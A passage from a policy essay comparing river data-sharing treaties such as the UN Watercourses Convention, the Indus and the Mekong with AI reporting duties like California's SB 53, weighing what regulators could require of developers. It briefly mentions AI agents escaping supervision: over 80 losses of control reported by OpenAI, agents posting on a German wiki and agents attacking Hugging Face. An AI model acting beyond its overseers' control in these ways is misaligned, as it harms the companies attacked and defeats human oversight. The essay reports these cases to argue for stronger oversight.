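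The survey probably overstates river cooperation, because it covered the best-organised basins and their own representatives supplied the answers. The United Nations' indicator for water cooperation is even easier to satisfy. More than 70 per cent of basins report exchanging data under it, but it counts any water data that countries exchange at least once a year. Simply counting AI laws with a reporting duty would similarly overstate how much developers disclose.

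Formal data-sharing protocols don't seem to help much, since only two of the ten basins that exchange river flow data daily have one. Mukuyu and colleagues suggest that countries may write protocols where exchange is already difficult, which would make the protocols look less effective than they are. They are more optimistic about online platforms, because three of the four basins that rely on them exchange flow data daily. But both basins that rely only on the telephone also exchange it daily, and with so few basins it is hard to attribute daily exchange to the technology.

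*Data sharing in transboundary water management* (2022), a review in *Frontiers in Water*, covered 277 articles and found only five that explicitly examined the role of data in conflict and cooperation over rivers. It attributes the poor state of data sharing more to politics, mistrust and national security concerns than to technical problems.

*Flow Variability and Data Sharing in Transboundary River Treaties* (Ansink, Gudmundsson and Houba, 2026) finds that river basins with more variable flow tend to have weaker data-sharing provisions. In the paper's model, a treaty's obligations can depend only on a public measurement of inflow, which is verifiable but imprecise and costs money to improve. If each extra unit of water is worth less than the one before, greater variability reduces the value of a more accurate measurement. The evidence from real treaties is descriptive, so it doesn't establish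 that variability causes the weaker provisions. But it is a reason to doubt that governments will automatically demand the most information where they face the most uncertainty.

### What "readily available" leaves out

The main global rule on sharing river data is Article 9 of the United Nations *Convention on the Law of the Non-navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997), which entered into force in 2014. It requires states to regularly exchange "readily available data and information on the condition of the watercourse", including related forecasts. The words "readily available" and "condition" limit what states must share.

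On an ordinary reading, data are readily available if a state already has them or can get them with little effort. An earlier draft in the United Nations records used "reasonably available", which might have required a state to make more effort. A state can ask its neighbour for data that aren't currently available, but it may have to pay for them, according to Paisley and Henshaw's *If You Can't Measure It, You Can't Manage It*.

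The word "condition" may matter more. Paisley and Henshaw quote the Helsinki Rules of 1966, in which an association of international lawyers recommended that states share information about a river's waters and their "use of, and activities with respect to" those waters. Article 9 mentions only the condition of the river. The Convention has a separate part on planned measures, such as new dams, but neither clearly covers the daily operation of an existing dam.

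A downstream state could still argue that Article 9 covers reservoir storage. The UN convention defines a watercourse as a connected system of surface waters and groundwaters, which would seem to include a reservoir on the river. The reservoir's operator surely records the water level. Planned releases are harder to include, because they are decisions about the river rather than facts about its condition. Article 31, reproduced on the UN Watercourses Convention website under *Data and Information Vital to National Defence or Security*, also lets a state withhold data vital to its defence or security, as long as it cooperates in good faith to provide as much as it can. The article doesn't specify who decides what is vital.

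None of this binds China, which voted against the Convention. India and Pakistan abstained.

An AI law limited to readily available information would omit facts that companies don't already record, which may include how long their agents work without supervision. California's duty to summarise "any" assessment of internal-use risks has a similar weakness, since it doesn't apply if a company makes no assessment. Lawmakers who want such information may have to require companies to collect it.

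### Matching AI reports to river data

No published work seems to compare river data agreements with AI reporting, so the analogy is made here. The closest pairings are:

| AI information | River information | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Gauge readings | A number that is easy to count and cheap to send, but gives no information about the operator's plans |
| Capability results | Dam designs | A description of what could happen, available before it does |
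| Facts about deployment | Releases and storage | The results of an operator's decisions, which can change from day to day |
| Incident reports | Flood warnings | A message sent only when something unusual happens |

A model's training compute stays the same however much the model is used, whereas the reading from a gauge below a dam changes with the river and measures water already on its way to the neighbour. Training compute may be closer to a reservoir's total capacity, which limits how much water the operator could hold but doesn't show how much is there.

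The nearest AI equivalent to a river gauge would be a running count of the tokens a model processes, which none of the AI laws described earlier requires. Such a count would be less informative than a gauge, because the harm from a million tokens depends on what they are used for, while a cubic metre of floodwater does the same damage whoever released it.

Dam designs are also more informative than capability results. An engineer can use the dimensions of a dam's gates and outlets to calculate the most water it could release in a second, but a capability evaluation can't establish the most a model could do, because a model that fails to write a working exploit in a test may succeed later with better tools or more time to reason. Pakistan was entitled to a plant's design six months before construction began in the river, and could object. Regulators usually receive AI test results around the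 time of release, when the developer has already built the model.

River data agreements and capability reporting share a weakness, in that people can have the same information and still disagree about how a plant or model will be used. In the Kishenganga dispute, India and Pakistan had the same drawings but disagreed about how the plant would run. Two experts could see the same score on a hacking test and disagree about the danger if one assumes that only vetted researchers will use the model and the other assumes that anyone can.

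Facts about deployment correspond fairly well to data on a dam's releases and storage. Use by customers resembles the water a dam releases, and a model that a company keeps for itself resembles the water it stores. But outsiders can estimate how much water has gone into storage from a reservoir's inflow and outflow, while no equation connects training compute and test scores to deployment. A company could train a model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, report that the model passed 70 per cent of its hacking tests, and then run either ten or ten thousand unsupervised copies.

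So the omission is more serious in AI, but also harder to fix. With figures for just two reservoirs, the Mekong countries could answer most of their questions about storage. AI reporting would need descriptions as well as totals to cover access, permissions and safeguards.

### Where the analogy is weakest

The largest difference is that a river agreement needs the upstream state's consent. According to Paisley and Henshaw, Jonathan Chenoweth and Eran Feitelson concluded in 2001 that countries will probably share data only if they all expect the benefits to outweigh the costs. An upstream state often expects few benefits, because it doesn't depend on its neighbour's readings.

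An AI company may see as little benefit in describing how it uses its models as an upstream state sees in sharing river data, but a legislature can require the company to do so and fine it if it refuses. California's investigators learned from OpenAI of more than 80 losses of control. Pakistan has obtained less information from India, despite a treaty and a favourable ruling. Narrow agreements may therefore be the most that a downstream state can get, but that is a poor reason for lawmakers to accept equally narrow reports from AI companies, which they can regulate.

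The contrast is weaker across borders. A small country with no frontier developers has little leverage over a foreign developer, much as Cambodia has little over China. Even where a government has power over a company, lobbying can narrow the law before it passes.

Downstream states also have a clearer idea of what they fear. A government worried about floods can ask for the flow rate at a particular station and a certain number of hours' warning. The IWMI brief *Data sharing in transboundary waters* recommends listing such needs first, then choosing data to meet them. It found that African countries mostly got the data they needed where they shared a dam or faced an obvious danger, as in the Zambezi and Pungwe basins, but not in the Limpopo or the Okavango. PreventionWeb's *Shared waters and data exchange* reports that exchange between Mozambique and Zimbabwe has improved flood forecasting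 in the Pungwe.

AI regulators can name some harms in advance, such as help with biological weapons. But in early 2026 they would probably not have thought to ask developers about agents leaving messages on a German wiki. Regulators therefore need ways to learn about surprises, such as near-miss reports and the power to ask new questions. They can also request basic facts that are useful whichever harm occurs. For example, the number of agents running without supervision matters whether the danger is sabotage, theft or an attack on another company.

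River data and AI reports also differ in timing. China sends readings from its Mekong stations twice a day, while most AI reports follow a release, a modification or an incident. Slow changes can easily go unreported between these events. If a company's unsupervised agents increased by 5 per cent a week, their number would nearly double in three months and grow more than twelvefold in a year, perhaps without any new release. Counting the agents every quarter would reveal this growth.

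More frequent reports help with routine supervision but not with emergencies. The Indus treaty's monthly figures have this limit, and quarterly AI figures would too. During an attack, for example, a regulator would need a separate, prompt incident report.

### What satellites can and cannot see

Satellites have partly made up for China's refusal to share storage data. Bangladesh has also used satellite observations of the atmosphere to forecast floods without relying on restricted upstream gauges, according to *Data sharing in transboundary water management*. These methods still need ground measurements for calibration, as the error in the Mekong estimates showed.

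Satellites can also find data centres. Their images show buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, which allow a rough estimate of how much power a site can use. Suppose the equipment suggests 140 megawatts, and each H100 chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The site could then hold about 100,000 chips, enough for a 10^26-operation training run within weeks. A regulator could compare this estimate with the owner's report, or use it to find an owner who hasn't reported.

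In a satellite image, a data center would look much the same whether its chips were training a model, answering customers or running agents on the company's own research. Heat might show how hard the chips were working, but not what they were working on. If several companies rented space inside, the image wouldn't show whose models were there. Satellites supply estimates of the operational data that river agreements leave out, but for AI they mostly supply another estimate of computing capacity, which is already the easiest thing to report.

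Outsiders can also learn about AI use by testing public models, and companies that come under attack can study their own records, as Hugging Face did. Much like a downstream gauge, those records showed what the agents had done only after it had reached someone else. A model that a company uses internally without disclosing it may leave no such evidence.

### Whether narrow agreements become broader

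One argument for accepting a narrow reporting duty is that it can grow. Companies and officials get used to exchanging simple information, and lawmakers require more later. The IWMI brief recommends this approach for rivers, with countries starting with the few measurements they need most and gradually adding others instead of trying to agree on everything at once.

Treaty practice offers some support. According to IISD, direct data exchange appeared in fewer than 20 per cent of the treaties signed before the Second World War and in more than 50 per cent of those signed after the Cold War. But these figures compare older treaties with newer ones, so they don't show that any particular agreement expanded. The survey by Mukuyu and colleagues can't show this either, because it recorded what each basin exchanged in 2019 but not what each had exchanged at first. A study that followed the same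 agreements for several decades would be much better evidence.

*Data exchange protocols in shared waters* reports that the Okavango commission in southern Africa has been revising its 2010 data protocol to cover groundwater as well as surface water. It also reports that limited resources and national interests have held back the existing protocol, so countries may not send groundwater data even if the commission adds it.

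China has also increased the amount of Mekong data it shares with downstream countries since 2002, but it still doesn't share the kind they most want.

Other agreements barely grew. The Living Library's *Rethinking cooperation* summarises a study of India and Bangladesh, in which Bangladesh asks for year-round data and India remains cautious. China and India extended their Brahmaputra agreement slightly before it expired in 2023. The Indus treaty was broad from the beginning but was still suspended, so starting with more doesn't guarantee lasting exchange. *When the law is unclear* (2023), which studies the Indus and the Tigris-Euphrates, notes that governments sometimes withhold river data for geopolitical reasons. Both broad and narrow agreements are vulnerable to that.

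On this evidence, river data agreements could plausibly expand over time to cover more stations, longer seasons and more frequent readings. They seem much less likely to expand to cover how an upstream state runs its dams, unless that state also needs the data exchange, as states did in the African basins that shared a dam or a flood risk.

AI reporting requirements are more likely to expand than river data agreements, because a legislature can add a question without the companies' agreement. The legislature would still need an occasion to reconsider its questions. For rivers, the IWMI brief recommends reviewing data needs periodically, for instance when countries revise their plans for the basin. California could use its yearly review of SB 53's definitions to ask officials what information about deployment they had needed that year but not received.
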